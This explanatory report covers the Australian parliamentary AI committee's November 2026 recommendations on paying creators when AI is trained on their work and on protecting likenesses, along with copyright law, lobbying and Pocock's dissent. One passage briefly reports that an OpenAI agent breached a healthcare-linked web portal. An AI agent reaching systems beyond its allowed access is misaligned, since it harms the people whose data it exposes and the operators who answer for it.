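# The Australian AI committee's recommendations on paying creators and protecting likenesses (November 2026)

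## The committee and the copyright law it reported on

On 24 November 2026 the Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the federal government make it easier and fairer for creators to earn money when companies train AI on their work. This is Recommendation 31 of more than 40 in the committee's final report, which also called for openness about training data and protection against AI-generated imitations of real people. The recommendations are not law. They are now with the government, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted that day, and the government may adopt them, adapt them or take no action.

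### What a joint select committee can do

A joint committee has members from both chambers of Parliament, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Parliament creates a select committee for a particular inquiry, and the committee ceases to exist once it has reported. A standing committee normally lasts as long as the Parliament that appointed it.

Such a committee gathers evidence by inviting written submissions and questioning witnesses in public. It can ordinarily compel people to appear and hand over documents, and parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from lawsuits over what they tell it. The members then finalise a report, and any who disagree may attach a dissent. The committee cannot amend an Act, set a licence fee, fine a company or order a minister to act. If the government wants to carry out Recommendation 31 by changing the law, it has to draft a bill and win a vote in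 both chambers.

Governments normally reply to a committee by tabling a written response that accepts, accepts in principle, notes or rejects each recommendation. Accepting in principle commits a government to very little. Replies can be slow. An earlier Senate committee on adopting AI published its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response some sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. A similar wait this time would push the reply into 2028. But ministers can introduce a bill before they respond formally, and the government had already signalled AI legislation for early 2027, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing by Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) from the law firm Clayton Utz.

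### How this one came about

The Coalition, the conservative opposition to Anthony Albanese's Labor government, proposed the committee. Labor agreed, and both chambers passed resolutions creating it on 20 August 2026. That day, shadow ministers Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* and described AI as a moral, strategic and economic challenge for the country.

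Jo Briskey, a Labor member of the House of Representatives, chaired the committee, and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam became co-chair. This follows custom fairly closely. A government member usually chairs and an opposition member serves as deputy, as Crikey (2022) explained in an article about a different committee. The members of a joint committee elect their own chair. Most members came from the two large parties. GetUp's petition *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026) named Kate Chaney, the member for Curtin, as the only independent.

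Webb and colleagues counted 13 areas of inquiry in the committee's very broad remit, including national security, productivity, living standards, data sovereignty (control over where Australian data sits and who can reach it) and the adequacy of existing laws. Another was the interaction of AI with intellectual property and copyright law, including the use of Australian creative, cultural and media content to train models. The lawyers called this one of the most actively contested areas of AI policy in Australia. They also described it as critical to investment in data centres, since AI companies want to know what they may lawfully copy before they build.

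The committee had about three months to do all of this. Submissions closed on 14 September, 25 days after Parliament created the committee, and the final report was due by 30 November. The petition's author took the short timetable as a sign that the major parties had very likely settled the findings beforehand, but offered no other evidence. The timetable does affect how closely the committee could have examined any single subject. Besides copyright, the hearings had to cover matters as different as workplace consultation and the security of health data.

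The committee's hearings ran through October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared early in the month and repeated the company's apology for a June incident in which one of its AI agents breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system. OpenAI did not disclose the breach until September. The committee held further public hearings in Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne in the week of 12 October, and by then it had sent the government its first advice.

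### The October letter

The committee wrote to Prime Minister Albanese on the night of Monday 12 October with more than six pages of early recommendations, much of them about security. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, and an immediate review of the protections on government data. It proposed a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI, which became a proposal for a dedicated committee in the final report.

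The members observed that overseas companies were training models on Australian content without paying the people who made it. Press accounts differ slightly on what the members requested. Xinhua reported that they asked the government to review its copyright settings. The news agency AAP, in The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), reported that they asked it to examine and change those settings so that Australian creators are paid and keep control of their work. Neither account includes a method of payment. Briskey told reporters that the committee had reached consensus on the letter, although not every member agreed with its overall approach.

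As soon as the letter was public, David Pocock, an independent senator, complained to AAP that the prime minister's office had checked and annotated a copy before the committee sent it. AAP saw the markups, in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock objected that this amounted to vetting the recommendations in advance, that the chair had had no time to consider changes, and that the committee's work was serving a political purpose instead of providing scrutiny. Briskey and Duniam both insisted that the committee was working independently.

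The markups are good evidence that an adviser to the letter's recipient read and commented on it beforehand. AAP did not report which passages the comments concerned or whether the committee adopted any of them, so it is unclear whether they changed the advice. Duniam's defence of the process carries some weight because he sits in opposition and had little to gain from protecting the prime minister's staff. The adviser's involvement is still sensitive for copyright, because ministers were then considering their own changes to the rules on AI training.

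### What copyright protects

Australian copyright comes from the Copyright Act 1968. The Act covers writing (including computer code), music, plays, artworks and photographs, and separately sound recordings, films and broadcasts. Protection is automatic, without registration, and for most works it lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. It applies to the particular expression, not to ideas, facts or general style. A novelist can object when a company copies her chapters, but she has no claim when a person or a machine writes detective stories that only imitate her style.

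The Act gives the owner several exclusive rights, of which the right to reproduce the work matters most for training. Reproducing a work, or a substantial part of it, in Australia infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed or an exception applies. Courts judge whether a part is substantial by its importance as well as its length.

An exclusive right lets its holder refuse a use as well as charge for it. Duniam told reporters in October that copyright holders need both control over how others use their material and compensation for it. After the final report, the music collecting society APRA AMCOS, which licenses many songwriters' works together and shares out the fees, emphasised control. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), it welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep that control. A law could separate control from compensation by guaranteeing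 every songwriter a fee while removing any power to refuse.

The copyright owner, usually called the "rights holder", is not always the person who made the work. An employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs, and authors and musicians often assign their rights to publishers and labels. Creators receive money paid to rights holders only to the extent that their contracts or the rules of the payment scheme provide for it.

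### Why training makes copies

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers by running it on large collections of text, images, sound or video. The developer first obtains the material, usually by downloading it from the web or acquiring files in bulk, and stores it. Software then removes duplicates and unwanted pages and saves a cleaned version. For a language model, another program converts the text into sequences of numbers representing words and parts of words, and saves those too. Several copies of a single novel may therefore be stored before the training run begins. During the run, the computers load the sequences into memory in batches, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers to reduce the error.

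On the ordinary reading of the Act, each of those stored files is a reproduction. Australian law excuses some temporary copies that machines make during a technical process, which is how people can lawfully browse the web. A dataset kept on disk for months so that engineers can reuse it is hard to describe as that kind of temporary copy.

It is less clear whether the finished model is itself a copy. It consists of numbers, not readable text, yet some models can reproduce passages from their training data nearly word for word. Courts in London and Munich gave conflicting answers within a week of each other in November 2025. The London judge held that an image model that did not store its training pictures was not an infringing copy of them, while the Munich court held that a language model contained reproductions of song lyrics it had memorised. The argument about payment does not depend on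 the answer, because the copying done before the model exists is enough to engage the right. The location of that copying does matter, because Australian copyright law governs acts done in Australia and the committee's complaint in October was about training overseas.

### Fair dealing, fair use and text and data mining

Australia's main copyright exceptions, called fair dealing, are narrow. The user must first show that the copying served one of a short list of purposes: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, reporting the news, legal proceedings and advice, or access for people with a disability. If it did, a court then considers whether the dealing was fair. Copying for any other purpose is not fair dealing, however useful or harmless it is.

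Research or study is the exception an AI company could most plausibly claim. The Federal Court read that purpose strictly in *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990), a case about a press-clipping business that photocopied articles for paying clients. The court refused the business the exception because it was selling copies, even though its clients may well have been doing research. A developer that did establish the purpose would still have to justify copying many whole works for a commercial product. The factors a court weighs include the effect on the market for the work and whether the user could have bought it at an ordinary price.

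Under American fair use, a court can excuse any kind of copying, not just copying for listed purposes. It weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. The outcome depends heavily on the facts. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled, in a case that authors brought against the AI company Anthropic, that copying books to train its models was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that US courts had made a handful of decisions on AI and that most of the cases were still to come.

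Rights holders sometimes describe American law as more favourable to them than it is. In a letter to Albanese in October 2026, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other industry groups wrote that the United States does not allow "unfettered use of copyrighted content" for AI training without negotiation. American law does limit such use, but where a court finds fair use, the developer does not have to negotiate or pay, which is why AI companies prefer the American rule to the Australian one.

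A text and data mining exception would settle the matter by statute, letting people copy works for computer analysis without permission or payment. Versions differ in who may rely on them and whether owners can opt out. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, and lets everyone else do the same unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. In late 2024 the British government favoured a similar plan, under which developers could train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected it, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

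The dispute over opting out is about whether developers or copyright owners should have to act. Copyright law ordinarily requires a developer to find the owner and ask permission. An opt-out system instead requires the owner to find the register or technical signal, use it correctly, and hope that developers obey it on every site where a copy of the work appears. The News/Media Alliance told Albanese that European experience shows such systems do not work in practice. The Alliance has an interest in the outcome, but the burden it complained of is real and falls hardest on individual creators who have no staff to monitor the web.

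Australia has no such exception, and in October 2025 its government ruled one out. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said that ruling it out gave certainty to Australian creators. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups, quoted her words back to the prime minister a year later. A company that copies protected works in Australia to train a commercial model therefore generally needs a licence already, but most creators lack a practical way to learn of the copying and the money to sue over it. Some may soon sue together, because a major plaintiff law firm is exploring a class action, according to Bansal (2026) in *AI is learning from creators' work*. Bansal thought that neither the lawsuit nor the committee's support for payment had yet resolved the hard question.

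Copyright does not protect a face or a voice as such. The copyright in a photograph of an actor usually belongs to the photographer, and the copyright in a recording of a singer often belongs to a record label. A company that copies the photograph or the recording may infringe those rights, but one that generates a new image of the same face, or a new song in a similar-sounding voice, may have copied nothing that the Copyright Act protects. Any remedy for the actor or the singer has to come from other laws, which were not written with AI imitations in mind.

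## What the report recommends for creators

The committee made broad recommendations on both AI training on creators' work without payment and AI imitations of real people. According to Bansal, Recommendation 31 called for the government to make it "easier and fairer" for rights holders and creators to receive payment from AI companies training large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. Related recommendations covered transparency about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses.

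Dynamic Business described the payment recommendation more loosely, as a mechanism to make payment easier to enforce when Australians' work is used to train AI models, without limiting it to language models or to training in Australia. The narrower version would leave out many creators and most of the training done so far. Bansal put only "easier and fairer" in quotation marks, so the other words may be a paraphrase, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them. The government would still have to settle each point before drafting a bill.

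### Who would receive the money, and from whom

The committee named rights holders and creators separately, which implies that some of the money should reach the people who made the work even when an employer or publisher owns it. Neither Bansal nor Dynamic Business reported a guaranteed share for creators, or a right to payment that would continue after they sold their copyright.

Dynamic Business referred to Australian creators and rights holders, but foreign ones might have to be paid too. Australia belongs to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which requires it to protect foreign authors as it protects its own. If payment for training were part of copyright, a company copying novels in Sydney would also owe money to American and British novelists. Most English-language writing comes from outside Australia, so much of the money could leave the country. A separate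 cultural levy might be easier to reserve for Australians, but it would be a different scheme from paying owners for the use of their work.

According to Bansal, the companies that do the training would pay. This fits a developer that builds a model from scratch, but several other businesses handle the same material. Some organisations assemble datasets and never train anything. A small Australian firm might fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further, on a few thousand articles. On any ordinary reading, that firm is training a language model in Australia, while a much larger company that did all its training in Texas is not. Without a threshold for size or revenue, the obligation could fall on local start-ups first.

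The word "training" matters particularly to news publishers because many AI products now look up articles when a user asks a question and summarise what they find. A product may copy an article to do this without training a model on it. A scheme limited to training would pay a newspaper nothing for that use, even if the summary replaced a visit to its website.

### What "easier and fairer" could mean

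Commercial AI training in Australia generally needs a licence already, so the committee was not asking for a new right to payment. "Easier" presumably refers to the practical difficulties of finding out that a company has copied a work, identifying the owner, agreeing terms and collecting the money.

APRA AMCOS told the committee in its submission that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. The society is an interested party, but it is well placed to know whether developers have approached it about music. If they have not, one possible reason is that they believe they can avoid paying, because they train overseas or expect nobody to sue. Another is that they find it impractical to negotiate with so many owners. Better enforcement would address the first problem, and simpler licensing the second. The absence of requests does not show which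 reason is correct, and APRA AMCOS argued that the companies should have to explain it.

Fairness could concern the size of the fee, the bargaining power of a lone photographer facing a trillion-dollar company, or how a publisher and its authors divide the money. In a July speech that the Digital Creators Coalition later quoted back to him, Prime Minister Albanese said that artists' control should extend to the price and value of their work. Even a generous fee might fall short of that standard if a tribunal set it, because the artist would not have chosen the price.

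In 2024 the Senate committee on adopting AI recommended that developers disclose the copyright works in their training data, license them and pay for them. Bansal's account of Recommendation 31 mentions payment but not a licence. Parliament could require payment without the owner's agreement, so supporters of voluntary deals and of a compulsory scheme can both cite the recommendation.

### Language models and the location of training

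Most image generators learn by removing random noise that the developer adds to pictures during training, whereas language models learn by prediction. If read literally, a recommendation about language models would cover novelists and journalists but not photographers whose pictures train a stand-alone image generator.

These categories overlap, however. Developers now train many leading chatbots on pictures and sound as well as text, so a photographer could be paid when a photograph is used to train a chatbot but not when the same photograph is used to train an image generator. Some music generators turn recordings into sequences of numbers and predict the next one, much as a language model does with words. A strict technical definition would include those generators and exclude ones built another way, even though the difference does not matter to songwriters.

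The committee more likely used "large language models" as a loose name for generative AI. Dynamic Business referred simply to AI models, and Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) described a new way to compensate artists and included the music industry among the objectors. A bill could avoid the difficulty by basing the obligation on what a company copies, regardless of the type of model it builds.

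The words "in Australia" are harder to explain, because they seem to limit Recommendation 31 to training done there. If so, the recommendation does not address the committee's complaint in October, reported by Xinhua, about unpaid training overseas. The phrase could conceivably describe where creators are paid rather than where companies train, but this is a strained reading of Bansal's sentence.

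The literal reading fits the rest of the committee's plans. The committee wanted advanced AI training to take place in Australia, where the copying involved would fall under Australian copyright law. Recommendation 31 would then set a price for training there. But a company could avoid that price by training elsewhere, unless Parliament found a way to attach an obligation to models trained abroad and sold to Australians.

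### Penalties and transparency

Copyright owners can already sue for damages, and a court can award more when the infringement is flagrant. With a penalty, a public authority usually brings the case and the money goes to the state, so penalising a developer would not by itself pay authors.

It is also unclear what a company would have to do to incur a penalty. It might refuse to pay an agreed fee, refuse to negotiate, conceal what it had copied, or train without joining a scheme. Punishing each of these would require a different legal duty, which Parliament would have to create first. Bansal and Dynamic Business reported no penalty amounts and named no enforcement body. The committee supported a proposed AI Safety Regulator, which the prime minister had already flagged on 10 November, but Dynamic Business connected it with safety and security, not with copyright.

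Transparency about training data matters because authors cannot seek payment for copying that a developer keeps secret. The recommendation could lead to anything from a short public summary ("books, news sites and licensed images") to a searchable list of individual works. A summary would help a regulator or researcher more than it would help a poet trying to find out whether a company had copied a particular collection.

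The committee also called for another kind of transparency. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, Jo Gaines, an executive at the software company Asana, described a proposed risk-based framework focused on transparency, accountability and human oversight. This kind of transparency normally concerns how an AI system operates and who answers for its decisions. A company could explain both fully without identifying any of the books it had copied, so a general duty of transparency would not necessarily help creators get paid.

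### Control over a likeness

Accounts of the likeness recommendation are brief and differ slightly. Bansal described it as protection against AI-generated likenesses. Lynette Owens of the security company TrendLife told Dynamic Business that the committee had recognised that people need more control over how AI-generated content uses their image, voice and likeness.

Laws that protect people from misuse of their likeness can differ greatly from laws that give them control over it. A law against misuse might prohibit a fraudster from cloning a woman's voice to ask her parents for money. She could seek a remedy, or the police could charge the fraudster, but she wouldn't gain a property right in her voice. A right of control would let an actor refuse or charge for the use of their digital replica (an AI-generated imitation of a real person), even in a harmless advertisement. Performers who earn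 a living from their faces and voices need something closer to the right of control, because they can lose work to an imitation that doesn't deceive or defame anyone.

Neither description amounts to a request for a new property right or refers only to further study. Owens's word "control" suggests a power to give or withhold consent, but it is an executive's summary, not statutory language. Her company works in a field where fraud is the main concern, which may have influenced her emphasis.

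Owens said that deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, put ordinary Australians as well as celebrities and politicians at risk of identity fraud. She also approved of the committee's view that banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms share responsibility for preventing scams. Her comments suggest that the committee had the general public in mind, not only professional performers. A law protecting everyone's likeness would have to allow for news reporting, satire and ordinary photography, and the published reactions don't explain how the committee would do this.

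### Copyright and the competition for investment

The committee's reasons for paying creators begin with its finding on control, which APRA AMCOS welcomed. Governments reply formally to recommendations, not findings, so ministers could accept Recommendation 31 and pay creators through a compulsory scheme without having to explain in their reply how the scheme respected that finding.

The committee also wanted Australia to attract AI companies. Bansal saw a conflict in the report between strengthening copyright and keeping the country attractive to investors. That conflict was already public in July, when Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reported that AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars in data-centre spending in return for a copyright exemption that would let them train on local work, and that Labor was split. Two days later, according to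 AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026), Albanese publicly rejected such demands and promised to protect creators from companies that used their work without consent, compensation or credit.

The companies' offer made some sense. A developer that trains in Australia has to copy its training collection onto computers there, and doing so without permission exposes it to Australian copyright claims. The argument is weaker for data centres in general, because many run finished models for customers, which does not require the original books and songs. Unless a court decides that the finished model is itself a copy, copyright mainly hinders sites built for training, so a threat to withdraw all data-centre investment over it would be less credible.

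The committee supported both kinds of development, with conditions. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* listed investment in data centres, computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. The committee also wanted national standards for this infrastructure's effects on energy and water. In October, it had proposed early access to new models as a condition of training. Justin Allen of the security company Huntress told Dynamic Business that the final report also included early access, for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

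Payment to creators could become another of these conditions. For instance, the government might refuse to approve a training site until its operator had signed licences, using the company's wish to build in Australia as bargaining power. None of the accounts of the report connects Recommendation 31 to site approval in this way. This condition would have little effect if companies had equally good sites in countries that did not require them to pay.

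### Pocock's dissent and the Coalition's support

David Pocock, the independent senator who had complained about the handling of the October letter, wrote a 69-page dissenting report. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, summarised the report and quoted him at length. The newspaper sympathised with Pocock's attack on large technology companies, but the proposals it listed are specific.

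Pocock wanted the government to leave existing copyright law unchanged, enforce it and help the parties reach licensing deals. Any later change would need full public consultation, the consent of a majority of rights holders, and thorough modelling of its effects on copyright worldwide. "Australia must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands," the senator said, comparing weak copyright rules to the low taxes that draw foreign companies there.

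Pocock and the committee agree that AI companies should pay creators, but disagree about whether making them pay requires a new law. The present Act already makes commercial developers ask permission, so Pocock argues that a new scheme could easily leave creators with less than they have now. This argument is persuasive for training in Australia, but weaker for creators whose work a company has copied in another country, where the Australian Act does not apply. Even in Australia, creators have to find the copying and pay for a lawsuit to enforce the law.

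The proposed majority vote would be difficult to hold because almost everyone who has taken a photograph or written a long email is a rights holder, and Australia has no register of them. The government could instead poll the members of collecting societies and trade associations, but that would give organised industries a veto and leave out most of the people whose work is on the web. The condition makes more sense as a political demand because it would stop ministers from claiming to help creators while the main creative industries objected.

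Pocock also complained that Labor and the Coalition had put foreign AI companies' interests ahead of Australians'. The dissent criticised the parties' "bipartisan approach" and said the committee had been silent or weak on several subjects of public concern. Pocock dismissed promises of "leverage", apparently the idea that hosting AI companies would give Australia influence over them. Pocock proposed a 5% levy on data-centre revenue and a pause on approvals until strict rules were in force. CPA did not report that any of the levy would go to creators, so it should not be treated as a copyright payment.

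Labor lacks a Senate majority and usually needs either the Coalition or the Greens to pass a contested bill. According to Cedar News, Labor won Coalition support for a new way of compensating artists, while the music industry remained opposed to any change. If that support lasted, the government could legislate without the Greens or Pocock, and despite the industry's opposition.

The Coalition has supported the aim of Recommendation 31 but has not yet seen a bill. Its members could support the recommendation and still vote against a bill that took away copyright holders' power to refuse use of their work, which might conflict with Duniam's earlier insistence on control.

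### Refusal and past training

The largest undecided question is whether creators could still refuse to let their work be used for AI. That depends on how a payment mechanism would work, which Bansal noted the committee did not specify. An author who objects to AI on principle may care more about being able to refuse than about any likely fee. The government was still consulting in early December.

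It is also unclear whether payment would cover training that has already taken place. This matters now because Shine Lawyers opened an investigation on 20 November into what could be Australia's first AI copyright class action. Bansal listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic among the developers the firm might sue. A class action would claim that the companies should not have copied the works without consent, while a payment scheme could treat copying as permitted so long as they pay. Bansal saw a tension between the two.

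A law that applied only to future training would leave claims over earlier copying intact. Parliament could instead try to legalise the earlier copying in return for a fee, but the Australian Constitution requires just terms when the Commonwealth acquires property, and copyright is property. Owners who lost their claims could argue in court that the fee was too low.

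## How the government came to consider a new licensing scheme

Recommendation 31 followed two years of argument over AI and copyright, during which the Australian government consulted repeatedly but never published a bill. In October 2025 it refused to let AI companies copy creative work for free. AI companies then offered large investments in data centres, while musicians and writers campaigned against any change that would weaken their rights. By September 2026 the government was consulting in private on schemes under which companies would pay but could copy most work without asking first.

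### The 2024 Senate inquiry

The Senate created its committee on adopting AI in March 2024. Three of the 13 recommendations in the committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) concerned creators. In Recommendation 8, the committee asked the government to keep consulting creative workers about the "unprecedented theft" of their work by multinational technology companies. It wanted these talks to take place in the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a forum that the government launched in 2023 for creative, media and technology organisations.

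Copyright infringement is legally distinct from theft, and no Australian court had ruled on AI training. The word "theft" remained in common use anyway, and the prime minister used it in July 2026.

In Recommendation 9, the senators demanded that developers disclose, license and pay for the works they train on. In Recommendation 10, they called for urgent consultation on how to pay creators fairly for commercial AI outputs based on copyright material used in training. A fee on outputs could also reach companies that train overseas and sell to Australians, but an output seldom shows which works contributed to it. The 2026 committee asked for less than the senators had on outputs, because its Recommendation 31, as Bansal reported it, concerns only training.

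### Ruling out free copying

Technology companies instead wanted copyright law to give AI developers a right to train on creative work. Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and head of the Tech Council, an industry body, argued for this in July 2025. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, then used an interim report to seek opinions on changing the Copyright Act, according to iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws*.

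The Commission suggested a new fair dealing defence for text and data mining, as Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025) explained. The defence would have been narrower than a blanket permission, because a court would still have decided whether each company's copying was fair. But a company whose copying was found to be fair would have owed creators nothing.

Prominent musicians objected before a Senate committee in October 2025. One said that an opt-out system would set individual artists against billion-dollar companies. Later that month, Attorney-General Rowland ended discussion of a copyright exception. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she said the technology sector's proposal would let developers use Australian work "for free and without permission", and that the government was not considering it.

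Rowland then gave the reference group three subjects to discuss. The first was whether to create a paid collective licensing framework under the Copyright Act or to leave licensing voluntary. The others were how copyright applies to material made with AI, and whether a small claims forum could make minor infringements cheaper to pursue. The department had already raised cheaper enforcement in 2022, but MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* noted that collective licensing for AI had never received this much attention.

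Rowland's October decision therefore ruled out only copying that was both free and without permission. In the same announcement, she opened the way to considering a scheme that would charge companies but let them copy without each owner's agreement. She also said that the government had no plans to weaken copyright protection, which creators could reasonably take as a promise that they would keep their power to refuse. The dispute in 2026 centred on these two readings of the decision.

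### The consultation and the April response

The department's consultation paper offered three options for AI training. The technology industry association AIIA (2025) described the first as the status quo, with voluntary licensing. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* listed the models under consideration as voluntary, collective and statutory licensing. Under a statutory scheme, the law itself grants permission in return for payment.

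Copyright Agency (2026), the collecting society for authors, publishers and visual artists, replied in December 2025 that it knew of no market failure in licensing text and images, meaning that developers who wanted a licence could get one. Although the society has an interest in the subject, its argument against intervention was not simply a bid for more business, because it already runs statutory licences for copying in schools and could expect to run one for AI. It also planned to take up the question of compensation for Australians whose work had been used to train AI in other countries, which the consultation did not cover.

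The Attorney-General's Department listed those who had taken part in the reference group or expressed interest in it. They included Adobe, Amazon Web Services, the magazine publisher Are Media, the Arts Law Centre, APRA AMCOS, the Australian Association of Voice Actors and two legal academics. Individual creators mostly had to rely on associations to speak for them.

The Australian Government responded to the Senate inquiry on 1 April 2026, addressing Recommendations 8, 9 and 10 together. It repeated that it was not considering a text and data mining exception, and said it was still weighing what the reference group had told it. It did not commit to making developers disclose their training data. Disclosure was not among Rowland's three subjects either, and the government said only that it might consult on other copyright issues later.

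The day before, Parliament had passed a separate reform, the Copyright Amendment Bill 2026, which created a scheme for works whose owners nobody can find. IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities* traced that bill to ministerial roundtables in 2023. The reform took about three years, with much less money at stake than in AI training, so a draft law on AI and copyright in early 2027 would be quick by comparison.

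### Data centres and the case for changing the law

Four months after Rowland's announcement, copyright came up again in the government's investment talks with Anthropic. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released a briefing note for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in New Delhi on 18 February. Officials hoped for major investments that would add to Australia's energy supply. They also wanted to understand Anthropic's problems with Australian copyright law and what alternatives it had explored outside the Copyright Act.

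Amodei met the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, in April. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026), officials wrote in their notes that Amodei had requested the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training, "particularly copyright reform". The notes are better evidence than anonymous reports of lobbying, but "copyright reform" could mean anything from an exemption to a simpler licence.

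Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, made a fuller public case. In The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), its chief executive argued that AI companies looking to train advanced models outside the United States were considering Australia. According to the article, the companies were ready to meet the government's conditions for data centres, but were not on track to agree terms with rights holders and might go elsewhere. Good Ancestors proposed a permit for AI training and a separate fund to support creators.

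If the permit were separate from the fund, a developer would not have to find and pay the owner of every work it copied. However, any payment to an author would be less closely tied to the use of their book. The argument's urgency depends on whether other countries offer similar land, power and political stability with easier copyright rules. Good Ancestors also had its own scheme to promote.

The sums became public over the following weeks. In late June, Senator Pocock's office received a tip about an industry proposal to provide at least $50 billion in data-centre investment and a creators' fund, supposedly worth $350 million a year, in return for a copyright exemption. Pocock called it the "ultimate dirty deal", according to Nelson Meers Foundation's *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws*. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright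 certainty* reported that the government and the ministers he named rejected his account. The $21.6 billion was for Anthropic alone.

The exact figures in the alleged deal come from Pocock's tip, but other reporting supports the general outline. Australasian Lawyer's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (2026), drawing on the Australian Financial Review, described a subscription-like fund that AI companies would pay into each year, alongside data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. The Australian Government put the country's data-centre investment in 2024 at US$6.7 billion, the second highest in the world. An extra $50 billion, even in Australian dollars, would be several times that amount, though companies would presumably spend it over several years.

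Accounts differ on whether Anthropic wanted an exemption. Hamilton Locke wrote that the company had not sought one, and had complained instead that the many smaller rights holders were difficult to find and license from. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) likewise reported that Anthropic was said to be offering a pool of money if there was a simple system for making deals with owners. A company could ask for such a system and still expect to pay for licences, whereas under an exemption it would need no licence and would contribute to a fund only as part of a political bargain.

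Josephine Johnston, Copyright Agency's chief executive, objected that the fund would leave creators' rights dependent on future governments and the generosity of technology companies. Michael Miller, the executive chairman of News Corp Australasia, told the companies to negotiate directly with the organisations whose content they wanted. Direct negotiation suits a large publisher with lawyers and a well-known archive better than it suits a freelance illustrator.

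Rowland, the Attorney-General, held to her position on copyright, while Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, was responsible for attracting AI investment. In the middle of the year, Rowland called together more than 70 companies and groups, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and News Corp. Capital Brief's *Labor to hear from OpenAI, Microsoft, News Corp* described this as the second phase of the dispute.

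Two deals suggest that copyright law was keeping AI training out of Australia, but not data centres in general. By mid-September Anthropic had signed its first Australian data-centre deal, reportedly to lease part of a $32 billion hub that the Singaporean developer Zerra DC planned in Queensland's Western Downs. The local council had yet to approve the hub. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that Anthropic would probably use it to run its Claude models, not to train them, unless the law changed. The year before, OpenAI had agreed to become the first major customer of another large data centre, built by the Australian company NextDC.

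The law firm Pinsent Masons nevertheless concluded that the choice of licensing framework would materially affect Australia's ability to compete for large-scale AI computing. The framework could matter because a site used to train models as well as run them might be bigger or be built sooner. Nobody outside the companies could say how much of the promised investment depended on copyright.

### The creators' campaign

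The creative industries had started organising before Pocock's tip. In May, 18 media organisations, including News Corp, Nine, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) and the Australian Writers' Guild, signed a joint statement opposing any softening of the government's position.

The larger protest came at the start of July, after reports that AI companies had trained models on Australian songs without permission. APRA AMCOS led a group of musicians and authors to Parliament House to meet Tony Burke, the arts minister. Those who gathered there included the musicians Mark Seymour and William Barton and the authors Anna Funder and Andy Griffiths (AdNews, *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations*, 2026). In an open letter, more than 7,000 people and organisations accused AI companies of wanting creators to absorb their legal liabilities before the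 companies listed on the stock market.

That accusation had some basis, because Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. An unresolved claim over past copying is a risk that investors have to consider when valuing a company, and a new law could have reduced that risk if it covered copying that had already happened. Neither the letter nor the published accounts of the lobbying established whether the companies had asked for such coverage.

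Leah Flanagan, who directs APRA AMCOS's programs for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander artists, said that some of the recordings in training datasets carry cultural knowledge and language, and that some had never been available for commercial use on any terms. Communities govern such recordings by their own protocols as well as by copyright. Payment would not resolve her objection, because a scheme that removed the power to refuse would put a price on material its custodians had never offered for sale.

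Rights holders overseas joined in with the *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), circulated by the music publishers' organisation IMPF and signed by APRA AMCOS, the ABC and publishers' associations. The letter asked for two principles: AI developers should obtain authorisation before using a work, and the parties should be free to decide the commercial terms. Together these amount to voluntary licensing, which the existing Act already allows.

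### The prime minister's promise

Albanese answered both campaigns in a speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, at the University of Sydney on 15 July. He promised that Australian writers, musicians, artists and journalists would keep ownership and control of their work, and that the law would spell this out. He said no company should train AI on that work without the artist's control, including over its price and value, and called anything less "theft".

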